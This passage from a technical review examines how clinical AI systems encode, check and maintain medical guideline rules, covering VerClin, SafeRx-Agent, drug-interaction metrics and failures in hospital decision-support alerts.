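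The team ran the programs on invented patients to produce about 5,000 ordinary questions and 5,000 what-if questions. The what-if questions hide one fact and change another. For example, one could describe the 82-year-old apixaban patient without giving a weight, state that 2.5 mg is the correct dose, and ask what should happen if the patient starts ritonavir. The model has to infer from the dose that the patient weighs 60 kg or less, then apply the label's advice against adding ritonavir at that dose.

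MedGuideX is first trained to imitate worked solutions, then given a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. This training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.9%. On 300 cases from guidelines left out of training, the model chose the right action 68.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% before training and 64.3% for a version trained on direct question answering. The gain was larger on pairs of cases where changing one fact should change the action. The model got both cases right in 51% of these pairs, up from 35%.

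The training teaches the model to respond to the facts that matter in a guideline. But the model still chose the wrong action in nearly a third of the new cases, and the system had no check that would have blocked those answers. Where a hospital has the executable rule and the patient's facts in structured form, it can run the rule instead. Training is more useful for cases that no rule covers exactly, or whose facts are recorded only in free text.

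Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, object that MedGuideX trains on a single reasoning path per case, although two clinicians can reach the same decision by different valid routes. Their method, GUIDER, also rewards the path. During training, the model generates several plausible paths for a case, and the program measures how closely the path in its answer resembles them. The reward is

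$$
R = R_{\text{answer}} \times (1 + \lambda R_{\text{path}}),
$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{path}}$ is the path score, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however well its reasoning resembles the guideline.

On MedGUIDE, a benchmark built from cancer guidelines, GUIDER scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for guideline adherence, each about three points above the best comparable method. However, the path score counts the words that two paths share and ignores anything of one or two characters, which includes most numbers in guidelines. "eGFR below 30" and "eGFR below 45" therefore count as identical, although the difference can change whether a patient should take metformin. Reference paths get more weight if they cover the guideline's steps, which may limit this problem.

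Like MedGuideX, GUIDER uses no guideline when it answers. Both systems therefore turn the rules into a kind of soft constraint.

### VerClin: matching rules before the model answers

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, which keeps the rules outside the language model. A symbolic program selects the guidance that applies to the patient, and the language model then writes the answer.

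Each rule starts as a piece of guideline text. A language model lists the findings that should trigger the rule and grades each as strong, moderate or weak. It also lists any exclusions (conditions under which the guidance must not apply) and gives the guidance a priority from low to critical. Software then compiles the triggers and exclusions into logical conditions built from "all", "any" and "not".

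A language model then turns the conversation with the patient into separate facts. For each fact, it records whom the fact concerns, whether the patient has or denies the finding, when it occurred, any value and unit, and the exact words that support it. This keeps a mother's diabetes from being counted as her child's, or last year's symptom as today's.

The matcher compares the rules with the facts and gives each condition one of four values: true, false, unknown or conflicting. A condition is conflicting if the conversation supports it in one place and contradicts it in another. For instance, a patient may first deny leg pain and later mention a sore calf. Ordinary three-valued logic would have to treat this as unknown, although "we have contradictory information" calls for a different question than "nobody asked". Two conditions combine as follows:

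| Values of the two conditions | Rule requires both | Rule requires either |
|---|---|---|
| true, unknown | unknown | true |
| true, conflicting | conflicting | true |
| false, unknown | false | unknown |
| false, conflicting | false | conflicting |
| unknown, conflicting | conflicting | conflicting |

Fan and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented 52-year-old man who has had chest tightness on exertion for four days. His first blood test for heart damage is normal, and he asks whether he can go home. He is also slightly short of breath, recently took a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which together could point to a blood clot in the lungs. If the rule for suspected clots requires breathlessness, recent long travel and leg pain, he meets all three conditions and the rule matches. The normal heart test can't cancel the match because it isn't one of the rule's conditions. A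 language model working alone might give the normal result more weight than the other findings.

Exclusions come next. A true exclusion removes the guidance even when a trigger is true, a conflicting one leaves the guidance unresolved, and an unknown one lets it through. Letting guidance through is sensible for the man with chest pain, since missing information shouldn't prevent an urgent assessment, but it is riskier for treatment. For example, a rule that recommends ibuprofen for knee pain except in advanced kidney disease would match a patient whose kidney function nobody had measured.

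Many conditions remain unknown at first because patients don't use the guideline's wording. VerClin has a language model reassess the unknown conditions that could still change the result. The model must choose one of the four values for each condition and cite the supporting facts. If the citation fails verification, the value returns to unknown. The matcher then runs again with the new values. The matcher always gives the same result for the same input, but much of that input comes from a language model's reading of the text.

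The matched guidance then goes to several copies of a language model, each acting as a different specialist. VerClin keeps a piece of guidance if at least one copy rates it as at least partly applicable, and about nine in ten pieces pass. It sorts these by the sum of their priority rank (0 for critical to 3 for low) and trigger rank (0 for strong to 2 for weak), lowest first. Critical guidance with a weak trigger (score 2) therefore comes before low-priority guidance with a strong trigger (score 3), so an unlikely but dangerous condition can appear near the top.

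Finally, GPT-5.2 receives the specialists' recommendations and the original guideline sentences, with an instruction to include the accepted guidance in its answer. Fan and colleagues state that the system does not check whether the answer does so. Similarly, exclusions remove guidance from the prompt, but GPT-5.2 may still recommend the excluded treatment from its own knowledge.

### How much the matcher adds

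The team compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 on its own and with GPT-5.2 plus the five closest passages from the same collection of guidance. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult health conversations, HealthBench Professional of 525 tasks from clinicians, and the third test of 211 questions on medical reasoning, safety and ethics from a benchmark called LLMEval-Med:

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
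|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 37.64 | 41.17 | 79.62 |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with text retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

VerClin scores 4.7 points higher than text retrieval on HealthBench Hard and 4.5 points higher on HealthBench Professional, and the two tie on the third test. Most of VerClin's improvement over GPT-5.2 alone on HealthBench Professional comes from access to the guidance, since text retrieval by itself adds nearly 29 points to GPT-5.2's score.

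Fan and colleagues extracted that guidance from HealthBench's own rubrics, the lists of points that graders look for in an answer, rather than from published guidelines. They write that they left out the test data to avoid leakage. But their analysis of the specialist step separates guidance written for the case at hand from guidance written for other cases, which suggests that the collection included material from the test cases. Text retrieval used the same collection, so it is a fairer baseline for VerClin than GPT-5.2 alone.

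The team corrected VerClin's rules by studying its failures on the target benchmarks, then finalized the corrections before the final scoring. Without them, its score on HealthBench Professional falls from 74.20 to 69.45, slightly below text retrieval. Without the step in which a language model fills in unknown conditions, it falls to 65.56. These results therefore show no advantage from formal matching alone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure performance fitted to the benchmarks. A convincing test would use rules from published guidelines and cases the developers had never seen.

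VerClin's clearer benefit is that a reviewer can trace each piece of guidance back to the rule, the trigger and the patient's words. If the man with chest pain gets no advice about a clot, the reviewer can find out whether the rule was missing, the facts were wrong, or the model's answer left out guidance it had been given. Text retrieval leaves no comparable record of why a passage applied.

### Checking the finished answer

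SafeRx-Agent applies its rules to the language model's output. Several copies of the model, each covering a medical specialty, propose drugs for the patient, and another copy merges the proposals. A program that doesn't depend on the model then always looks up every drug in two tables, one of interactions from TWOSIDES and one of contraindications from FDA drug labels.

The decision about what to do with a flagged drug does. A language model reads the patient's record and either keeps the drug or removes it. It may keep one, for example, if the patient has tolerated the same combination before. These are the results on MIMIC-IV before and after the check:

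| Language model | Sets with a flagged interaction | Drugs per patient | Prescribed drugs found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% → 28.2% | 8.7 → 6.2 | 38.4% → 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% → 79.8% | 15.8 → 14.4 | 55.2% → 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.8% → 37.0% | 9.7 → 6.8 | 39.8% → 32.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.6% → 35.9% | 7.4 → 6.5 | 32.8% → 34.2% |
| Real prescriptions | 30.1% | 9.2 | – |

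The check nearly halved the share of flagged drug sets for GPT-5.2 but barely changed it for Sonnet 4.6, although both models had the same tables and instructions. A program that removed every flagged drug would have brought both shares to zero. The remaining interactions result from the models' decisions to keep some flagged drugs, and nobody tested whether those decisions were right. Wang and colleagues leave clinician review for future work.

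Part of the improvement comes from recommending fewer drugs. GPT-5.2's average set of 8.7 drugs forms about 34 pairs, while 6.2 drugs form about 16. The check also removed drugs that the doctors had prescribed. Qwen3's recall went up, but the check can't have caused this, because removing drugs can't add a correct one. The before and after figures must come from separate runs or differ in some other way, so small differences in the table mean little.

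Letting a model keep flagged drugs avoids the drawbacks of a blanket ban, but it also lets the model decide when to break a rule. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues instead propose that software block all violations of hard rules and allow departures from softer ones only if a clinician signs for them and records a reason. Their example of a hard rule is that doctors shouldn't give cetuximab, a bowel cancer drug, when the tumor has an activating mutation in the KRAS gene. They would also apply the rules at every step of the system's work, including searches and calls to other software, because a filter at the end acts only after a wrong fact has influenced the rest of the work. They haven't built this system, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

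ATLAS, a system for older patients with several diseases, releases its output only after it passes the checks. According to *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026), one check traces each claim to its evidence and another looks for unresolved safety conflicts. If either fails, the affected decision goes back for revision. When recommendations overlap, advice to avoid a drug overrides advice to use it with caution, which overrides a recommendation to use it. ATLAS enforces more than SafeRx-Agent does, but it can still miss conflicts that its checks don't cover.

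The facts that trigger a rule are harder to recognize in free text than in a list of drug codes. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a pharmacy system in which a language model looks up contraindications with software tools. In an early version, the lookups often went wrong because the model gave the tools the wrong term. When a customer's allergy resembled several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model chose the first match, gave no term, or reused the customer's own words. The developers added a separate tool to find the closest term. Customers may also use different names for a condition than the table does. Someone with celiac disease is unlikely to call it "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", and if the table lists only that name, a correct rule will never apply.

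A language model's answers can also be checked without encoding any rules. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists trace the correct path through a US lung cancer guideline for 121 patients, then asked language models to do the same. To spot wrong answers, they trained a small classifier on how often a model's answers matched each other and those of other models. It gave a correct answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 80% of the time. The score can help decide which cases a clinician should see first, but it does not make a model follow the guideline. It will also be high when several models make the same mistake.

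### What happens when an answer fails

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, studied where to send a case after a check finds a problem, using five language models at Duke University. Their program applies fixed rules to each answer, covering its format, whether it stays within the model's permitted role, how it handles missing information, and its use of other software. The program doesn't check answers against a drug-interaction list. An answer can pass, go back to the model for up to two repairs, or fail.

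The researchers compared two ways of handling failures. In one, the program withholds the failed answer and refers the user to a clinician. In the other, no clinician is available and the answer goes out anyway. With referral, at most 6% of what users saw broke a rule, whichever model they used. Without it, the rate ranged from 0% to 50% under the best repair method, and other settings reached 82%. These are the results for 200 invented cases with the repair method that the team recommends:

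| Model | Violations without any check | Violations with referral | Answers delivered with referral | Violations without referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

With referral, the five models look almost equally safe, but Qwen achieves this by withholding nearly half of its answers. A hospital that used it would need clinicians to handle all of those cases. The study doesn't show how those cases would turn out, because no clinician took part. The program replaced each failed answer with a fixed message to consult a healthcare provider and counted the case as safe.

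The models differ mainly in how well they correct their answers. In the standard repair setting, Sonnet 4.5 fixed 21 of the 22 answers that the program sent back on these cases, while Qwen fixed 5 of 103. Qwen often failed to produce the structured summary that the rules need, and without it the program couldn't give the model specific corrections. Size also helped. On 2,935 cases drawn from patient encounters at three hospital sites, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had a 2.4% rate of violations without referral, compared with about 65% for the 8-billion version.

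When the team trained the smaller Llama on 1,920 safety examples, its violation rate without the check rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks, mostly because the model stopped producing the summary in the right format. Training on another 400 examples that taught the format brought the rates below their original level. The check and referral kept violations below 2% throughout, even when the model had become worse.

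Wu and colleagues also ran the smaller Llama on HealthBench Hard. No answer that reached the user broke a rule, but the answers scored only 2% to 7% on the benchmark's rubric, compared with about 50% for VerClin. Before training, the program had let through fewer than one answer in ten.

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 outputs from the larger Llama without knowing which had passed. Of the 30 answers that had passed, the physician judged five potentially harmful, including two potentially catastrophic ones. With so few cases and one reviewer, the true share of harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The physician judged none of the 20 referral messages harmful, but all of them lacked critical information because they only told the user to consult a provider. Because the physician saw these messages in place of the original answers, the review can't measure how many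 good answers the program withheld.

All five harmful answers contained errors of clinical reasoning that the rules weren't written to detect. They included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug. A contraindication table might have caught the drug if it listed the reason against using it. The other two are mistakes about what is wrong with the patient, which a list of drug rules can't detect.

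## Keeping the rules current

A rule that was correct when a developer wrote it can become wrong although nobody has edited it. This happens in four ways:

- new evidence shows that the rule's advice was mistaken
- a regulator or professional society changes the label or guideline behind the rule
- the hospital changes the codes for the drugs or tests that the rule looks up
- the data that reach the rule change, for example to a different unit, while the rule stays the same

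### A label that lagged behind the evidence

In April 2016, the FDA changed the kidney rule for metformin, a diabetes drug it had approved in 1995 (FDA, 2016). The kidneys remove metformin from the body, and a buildup can cause lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal excess of acid in the blood. The old label therefore ruled out metformin for patients with kidney disease, identified mainly by a blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL in men or 1.4 mg/dL in women. The new label uses estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which also takes age and sex into account.

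The agency based the change on four studies published much earlier, between 2002 and 2012, the last of which covered 51,675 Swedish patients. It received petitions to reconsider the label in October 2012 and April 2013, announced the change three years after the second petition, and confirmed another year later that the labels had changed. Throughout that time, a program that enforced the label perfectly would have withheld metformin from patients who could take it safely.

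Guidelines can lag in the same way. Altammami and colleagues put the traditional development time at 18 to 24 months, so a guideline can already be missing important trials when it is published. How long its advice then stays valid varies too much for a single figure. Metformin's creatinine limits lasted 21 years, while some early advice on treating COVID-19 lasted only months.

### One patient under both rules

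Consider a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, now standard in the US, gives the eGFR of a man with a creatinine above 0.9 as

$$
142 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.2} \times 0.9938^{\,\text{age}} = 142 \times 0.501 \times 0.689 \approx 49 .
$$

The old rule barred metformin for him and the new one allows it. The limits announced in 2016 still apply in Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets* (2025), a label dated 26 February 2025. As rules, the two versions look like this:

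```
VERSION 1
man with creatinine >= 1.5, or woman with creatinine >= 1.4:  do not use

VERSION 2
eGFR below 30:                             do not use
eGFR 30 to 45, not yet taking metformin:   do not start
eGFR 30 to 45, already taking metformin:   weigh benefits and risks
eGFR above 45:                             allowed
```

Five invented patients show the effect of the change:

| Patient | Creatinine | eGFR | Taking metformin? | Version 1 | Version 2 |
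|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 60 | 1.6 | 49 | no | do not use | allowed |
| Man, 60 | 1.9 | 40 | no | do not use | do not start |
| Man, 60 | 1.9 | 40 | yes | do not use | weigh benefits and risks |
| Man, 60 | 2.6 | 27 | yes | do not use | do not use |
| Woman, 78 | 1.3 | 42 | no | allowed | do not start |

The new rule is looser for most of these patients but stricter for the woman. Older people often produce less creatinine because they have less muscle, so a rule that ignores age can make poor kidney function look normal. The old label also mentioned "abnormal creatinine clearance", another measure of kidney function, which might have excluded her. A developer who encoded only the two creatinine limits would have missed this.

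### What each design needs after the change

In a rule check or a hard limit, a developer edits the rule and the new version applies to the next patient. But updating the metformin rule takes more than changing a number, because version 2 also checks whether the patient already takes metformin, which version 1 didn't. FDA also requires patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 to stop metformin at or before a scan that uses iodine-based dye, so the program needs data on planned scans.

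To keep a retrieval system current, someone has to add the new document and remove the old one. The website NDClist has a copy of Direct Rx's *Metformin Hydrochloride* label that still gives the creatinine limits. A search for passages about metformin and kidney disease could return this copy, the 2025 label or both, because similarity in meaning doesn't depend on a document's date. The DrugBank entry behind SEMPA's metformin decision gives another limit, an eGFR of 45. A developer can reduce the confusion by storing a date and status with each document and excluding superseded ones before the search.

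A model that learned the rule in training must be retrained when the rule changes. For a model like MedGuideX, the developer would correct the small program for metformin, generate new questions from it, delete the old ones and train again. Even then, the model may have read the old limits many times in its original training text. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) lists slow guideline updates as a weakness of language models adapted to medicine, and up-to-date information as a strength of retrieval.

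### Why old prescriptions keep teaching the old rule

A penalty can only lower a drug's probability, so retraining a recommender with a corrected penalty is enough when a regulator bans a combination, but may not be when a regulator lifts a ban. After a ban is lifted, the developer removes the penalty, and training fits the model to what doctors prescribed. The older records date from when the ban was in force, so the retrained model may still recommend the combination too rarely.

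Suppose doctors gave metformin to 20% of patients like the 60-year-old under the old label and give it to 60% under the new one. If 80% of the training records predate the change, the share in the training data is

$$
0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 28\%.
$$

A well-fitted model would give metformin a probability of about 0.28. With EviDrug's selection threshold of 0.3, the model would never recommend the drug to these patients, although most of them now receive it. A rule check couldn't correct this, because it can remove a drug from the model's answer but usually can't add one. The outdated rule would still affect the model's scores after the developer had corrected it everywhere else.

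All of MIMIC-III's records and many of MIMIC-IV's predate the 2016 change. FDA found that doctors often prescribed metformin to patients with mild to moderate kidney disease despite the label, so a model trained on these records may learn the old rule less strongly than in the invented example.

A developer can give recent records more weight or drop older ones, which leaves fewer examples of rare drugs. Another option is to add each prescription's date as an input so the model can learn that practice changed. Neither works well in MIMIC-IV, because its dates are given in three-year windows and a stay from around 2016 could fall on either side of the change.

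### When codes and data change

Hospitals can also break a medically correct rule by changing the systems around it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital for patients on amiodarone, the heart drug in the running example. Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so the alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

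The failure was hard to see because it developed slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got code 7099, but they wouldn't have triggered the alert in their first year even if it had worked. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher noticed the problem in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then it had appeared 23,519 times against an expected 33,293, a shortfall of 29%. The number of patients affected was smaller than the 9,774 missing alerts, since one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

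The same kind of alert can also fire when it should not. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 failures from 14 US sites. At one site, the laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". The alert no longer recognized the results and kept firing for patients who had already been tested, whereas a new code for the drug silences it.

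Changing a drug's code could cause more trouble in a constrained recommender. If the interaction graph still used amiodarone's old code, the program would treat the drug as having no interactions, and a hard limit on interactions would push the program toward recommending it.

In other cases the codes stay the same but the values change. One site changed its internal unit for weight from pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight in calculations stopped working correctly. In the apixaban rule, for example, a developer whose records were in pounds would write the 60 kg limit as 132. After the change, a 100 kg patient would count as underweight and, if they also had high creatinine, would get half the labeled dose.

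The same problem arises less obviously with kidney function, because FDA asked for an eGFR without specifying an equation. For the 60-year-old man, the older MDRD equation, without its adjustment for Black patients, gives about 44 instead of 49. If a laboratory switched from MDRD to the newer equation, he would therefore move from "do not start" to "allowed" with the same blood sample and the same metformin rule.

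A rule can also fail when an outside service it depends on fails. At Brigham and Women's, an alert suggested drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who weren't taking one, and it relied on a separate service to identify the right drug classes. After someone restarted the server, the service returned no drugs for these classes. The alert then appeared for heart patients already taking aspirin, about 69,600 more times than expected in 19 days.

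Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior doctors in charge of hospital information systems. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 had seen one that involved changed codes or data fields. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so these shares may not hold for hospitals in general. The studies count a malfunction only when a rule doesn't work as designed, so they leave out rules that correctly enforce outdated advice.

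### Version control, tests and monitoring

A second failure at Brigham and Women's shows why a hospital needs a reliable history of each rule. An alert recommended the lead tests that Massachusetts law requires for two-year-olds. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status but left the required values blank. The system treated the blank conditions as false, so the alert stopped firing for 850 days. The team estimates that about 177,000 alerts were missed.

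The staff's change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic log had a fault, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. With version control, the system itself records every edit, who made it and why, and can restore an earlier version. A record for the metformin rule could look like this:

```
rule         metformin and kidney function
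version      2 (replaces the creatinine limits)
source       metformin label, section on renal impairment, 6 Feb 2023
valid from   8 Apr 2016
review       when the source section changes, or after 12 months
owners       two named pharmacists
```

Keeping version 1 with an end date is also useful, because anyone auditing a 2014 prescription should judge it by the rule in force then.

The lead alert would also have failed a regression test, which reruns stored cases after every change and compares the results with the expected ones. The hospital had no such test for rules that nobody meant to edit. The five metformin patients could serve as stored cases. After the 2016 update, four of their five answers should change, and the answers from all other rules should stay the same.

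Stored test cases can become outdated too. A test patient created in 2008 would carry amiodarone's old code, so the broken alert would keep passing the test. The test cases therefore need to take their codes from the current drug dictionary. They also need to run in the live system, because 7 of the 68 failures in the later collection arose when staff moved rules between the development, test and live versions of the software. Some hospitals forbid tests in the live system, which makes such failures harder to find.

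Monitoring covers changes that don't trigger a test. At one hospital, the connection to an outside service that checks orders for scans failed, and an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring caught it. A sudden drop is easy to detect, while the amiodarone alert's slow decline would have been much harder. A direct check for drug codes that no rule recognizes would have found the amiodarone problem on the first day.

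Relying on users to report failures is a poor substitute. They reported 37 of the 68 failures, but they notice unwanted alerts more readily than missing ones. In the collection, 33 rules raised alerts when they shouldn't have and 18 failed to raise them when they should have, and the true share of missing alerts is probably higher.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to review a rule even when nothing seems wrong. But if a contraindication switches off when it expires, patients lose a protection because someone missed a deadline. Wright and colleagues found a similar failure in a flu vaccination reminder that a staff member had to switch on every season. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the reminder never appeared. It is safer to keep an expired prohibition active, mark it as overdue and notify more than one person.

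Because advice ages at different speeds, a fixed review period will be too long for some rules and too short for others. A change in the source is a better trigger for review. FDA distributes drug labels as structured files with a date for each section. In Cardinal Health's file, the section on kidney function dates from February 2023, although the label itself dates from February 2025. A program that checks the section's date could alert the rule's owner when the kidney advice may have changed and ignore edits elsewhere. It would miss new evidence that hasn't reached the label, so regular reviews are still necessary.

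### Living guidelines and their automation

A living guideline addresses the delay at its origin. Its authors search for new evidence continuously or on a schedule and update only the recommendations it affects, instead of revising the whole document every few years. Altammami and colleagues, in their October 2026 review, looked for software that automates this work. They found 47 studies and sorted them into four stages, with some studies counted in more than one:

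| Stage | Studies | What the software does | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 | finds new research | one search method found 80% of the relevant papers, another only 40% |
| Extraction | 15 | turns text into structured facts | F-measure of 82% for clinical actions and 72% for patient states |
| Encoding | 26 | writes or checks executable rules | 72% to 79% of suggested terms were correct |
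| Evaluation | 17 | grades evidence or guidelines | a language model scored guidelines 12.5% higher than people did, on average |

Retrieval has the fewest studies of any stage and is arguably the weakest for keeping rules current, although the review doesn't rank the stages. If the search misses a trial, no later stage can use it. The search method that found 40% of the relevant papers had a precision of 88%, but precision matters less here because a person can quickly discard an irrelevant paper. According to the review, language models can't yet carry out searches and screening reliably on their own, but this conclusion rests on a 2025 study of appendicitis guidelines and may not apply to current models.

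Language models can overrate the quality of guidelines. In both studies that compared them with human appraisers, the models gave higher scores, partly because they counted requirements as met when the text didn't mention them. They took under three minutes per guideline, compared with an hour and a half for the appraisers. Their speed makes them useful for choosing which guidelines an expert should read first, but their scores aren't reliable enough for deciding whether to change a rule.

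In a 2009 system, a new version of a guideline inherits the rules for every unchanged passage, and people re-encode only the edited text. Keeping the unchanged rules matters more now that language models can translate guidelines into rules, because a model that retranslates the whole guideline may also change rules whose source text is the same. The method of Gupta and colleagues saves the result of each step, so a developer could rerun it on only the edited sentences. A 2020 project stored the core guideline separately from each hospital's local changes, which makes it easier to update one without losing the other.

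None of the 47 studies connected all four stages in a working guideline program, and none tested a tool inside one. A hospital that wants to keep its rules current therefore still needs people to read new guidelines and drug labels.

### Who maintains the rules and who pays

It is often unclear who is responsible for maintaining the rules. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes maintenance as often neglected and reports that even the most advanced institutions struggle to keep their rules up to date. Wright and colleagues argue that the hospital is ultimately responsible, even for rules it buys, and that vendors should supply tools to monitor the rules and find everything that depends on a code before the code changes.

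One hospital team assigned three clinical pharmacists to manage its rule set, according to *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*. Each new rule needs approval from the wider pharmacy team and from a committee that includes physicians and laboratory specialists. Such an arrangement mainly requires staff time, for as long as the rules are in use. Altammami and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether automation would reduce that time.

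A free source may close if whoever funds it stops paying. On 2 January 2024, the US National Library of Medicine closed an interaction service that any program could query without a license. The service combined DrugBank with the government's list of high-priority interactions and a list of drugs known to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. These sources may still be available, but developers who relied on the service now have to obtain them, match their codes and keep them up to date. A program that treated a failed query as "no interactions found" would have approved every combination after the closure.

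The library's notices also show that NDF-RT, one of the two free sources that Peters and colleagues compared, was discontinued. Its final version appeared in February 2018, so any interaction rules still based on it are more than eight years old.

A commercial license pays for editors to keep a list current, but the hospital still has to do some work itself. DoseSpot's *Transitioning to API v2 and the Medi-Span Drug Database* told customers of its prescribing software that the Lexicomp data on its platform would stop receiving updates. Customers had to begin moving to Medi-Span before 30 April 2024, and their own developers had to do part of the work.

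## What a low violation rate does and does not measure

A model can follow correct, current rules and still be bad for patients. Papers on constrained models often go straight from "fewer violations" to "safer", but that step is an argument with three premises:

1. The encoded rules pick out acts that harm patients.
2. The model breaks these rules less often.
3. Nothing else about the treatment gets worse.

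If all three hold, patients who get the model's treatment are safer. Each premise can also be false while the violation rate looks excellent.

### Whether flagged pairs are harmful

Many recommenders treat every drug pair on their interaction list as harmful, even though doctors prescribe many of these pairs. *DNMDR* (2025) describes a recommender that learns from one graph of pairs that doctors prescribed together, which it treats as acceptable, and another of pairs that interact, which it treats as forbidden. The same pair can be in both graphs. The recommender in *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) has a similar conflict, because its training objective penalizes flagged pairs and rewards any pair that doctors prescribed together at least once. With equal weights, the penalty and the reward would cancel for a pair in both groups.

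Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Safe Medication Recommendations with Molecular Graph and DDI Graph Embedding*, stopped using the DDI rate because real prescriptions contain flagged pairs. To test their recommender, Carmen, they counted only the flagged pairs that no doctor had prescribed in the test data. Carmen never recommended such a pair in 20 test runs. A version without its interaction module did so in 17 of the runs, and a version with SafeDrug's penalty recommended three such pairs in a single run. Chen and colleagues write that the module "guarantees safety", but their evidence involves only a handful of drug pairs.

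Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HiRef*, took up the objection and left the DDI rate out of their main results. They point out that TWOSIDES, which they used as their list, records statistical associations, and that doctors often prescribe the pairs it flags. A model that strictly avoids those pairs has to depart from ordinary practice and may lose accuracy. Their appendix does report the DDI rate, which is worse for HiRef than for SafeDrug on both MIMIC datasets. It also reports Chen and colleagues' measure as a rate. On MIMIC-IV, four of the models compare as follows:

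| Model | DDI rate | Rate of flagged pairs that no doctor prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 0.0659 | 0.00006 |
| GAMENet | 0.0773 | 0.00039 |
| HiRef | 0.0924 | 0.00009 |
| LEAP | 0.1261 | 0.00006 |

LEAP has nearly twice SafeDrug's DDI rate but ties with it on the second measure. GAMENet has a lower DDI rate than HiRef but does much worse on the second measure. A developer could therefore reverse some comparisons by switching measures.

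The numbers in the second column are so small because a single prescription removes a pair from the count for every patient. This removes more than 99% of the flagged pairs for all the models that Chok and colleagues compared. A larger test set removes more pairs, which may be why HiRef scores better on this measure on MIMIC-IV than on the much smaller MIMIC-III, although its DDI rate is higher on MIMIC-IV.

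The objection is right that a list of statistical associations is a poor guide to harm, but doctors' habits don't prove that a combination is safe. Doctors sometimes recognize that a use is safe before the rule changes, as when they gave metformin to patients whom the old label excluded. But they also make mistakes, and Chen and colleagues' measure treats a drug pair as acceptable for everyone even if one doctor prescribed it by mistake, or one patient tolerated it under close monitoring that other patients won't get.

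Grading interactions by severity answers part of the objection. Suppose a model recommends 100 flagged pairs, of which five are dangerous. A penalty that removes 40 of the harmless pairs lowers the count by 40% but prevents no harm, while one that removes only the five dangerous pairs lowers it by 5% and prevents all the harm that the list could identify. Chok and colleagues also report a version of the DDI rate that gives more weight to pairs with higher confidence scores in TWOSIDES, but these scores don't measure severity, since an association with mild nausea can be more certain than one with a fatal heart rhythm.

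*MedConsultBench* counts only severe interactions. In the real online consultations that serve as its baseline, the share of drug pairs with such an interaction was 0.0000, compared with 0.015 for GPT-5.1 at its high setting and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. The complaint that doctors routinely prescribe flagged pairs therefore doesn't apply to the benchmark's list of interactions. The comparison makes the list look somewhat better than it is, because online patients probably take fewer drugs than intensive-care patients, and because the developers used prescription statistics to build their drug rules.

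A severity grade describes a pair of drugs, but the danger also depends on the patient. Agarwal and colleagues note that their interaction limit ignores severity, dose, timing, the reason for the prescription, allergies and organ function. Rules also miss harms that nobody encoded. In the Duke study, for example, a physician found errors of clinical reasoning in answers that had passed the check.

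### Scoring a model with its own training rules

Developers often use the same list of drug interactions to train a model and to measure its violation rate. A low violation rate then shows that the training worked, but it can't reveal mistakes in the list. If a dangerous pair is missing, training doesn't discourage it and scoring doesn't count it. The model also gets credit for avoiding harmless pairs that are on the list.

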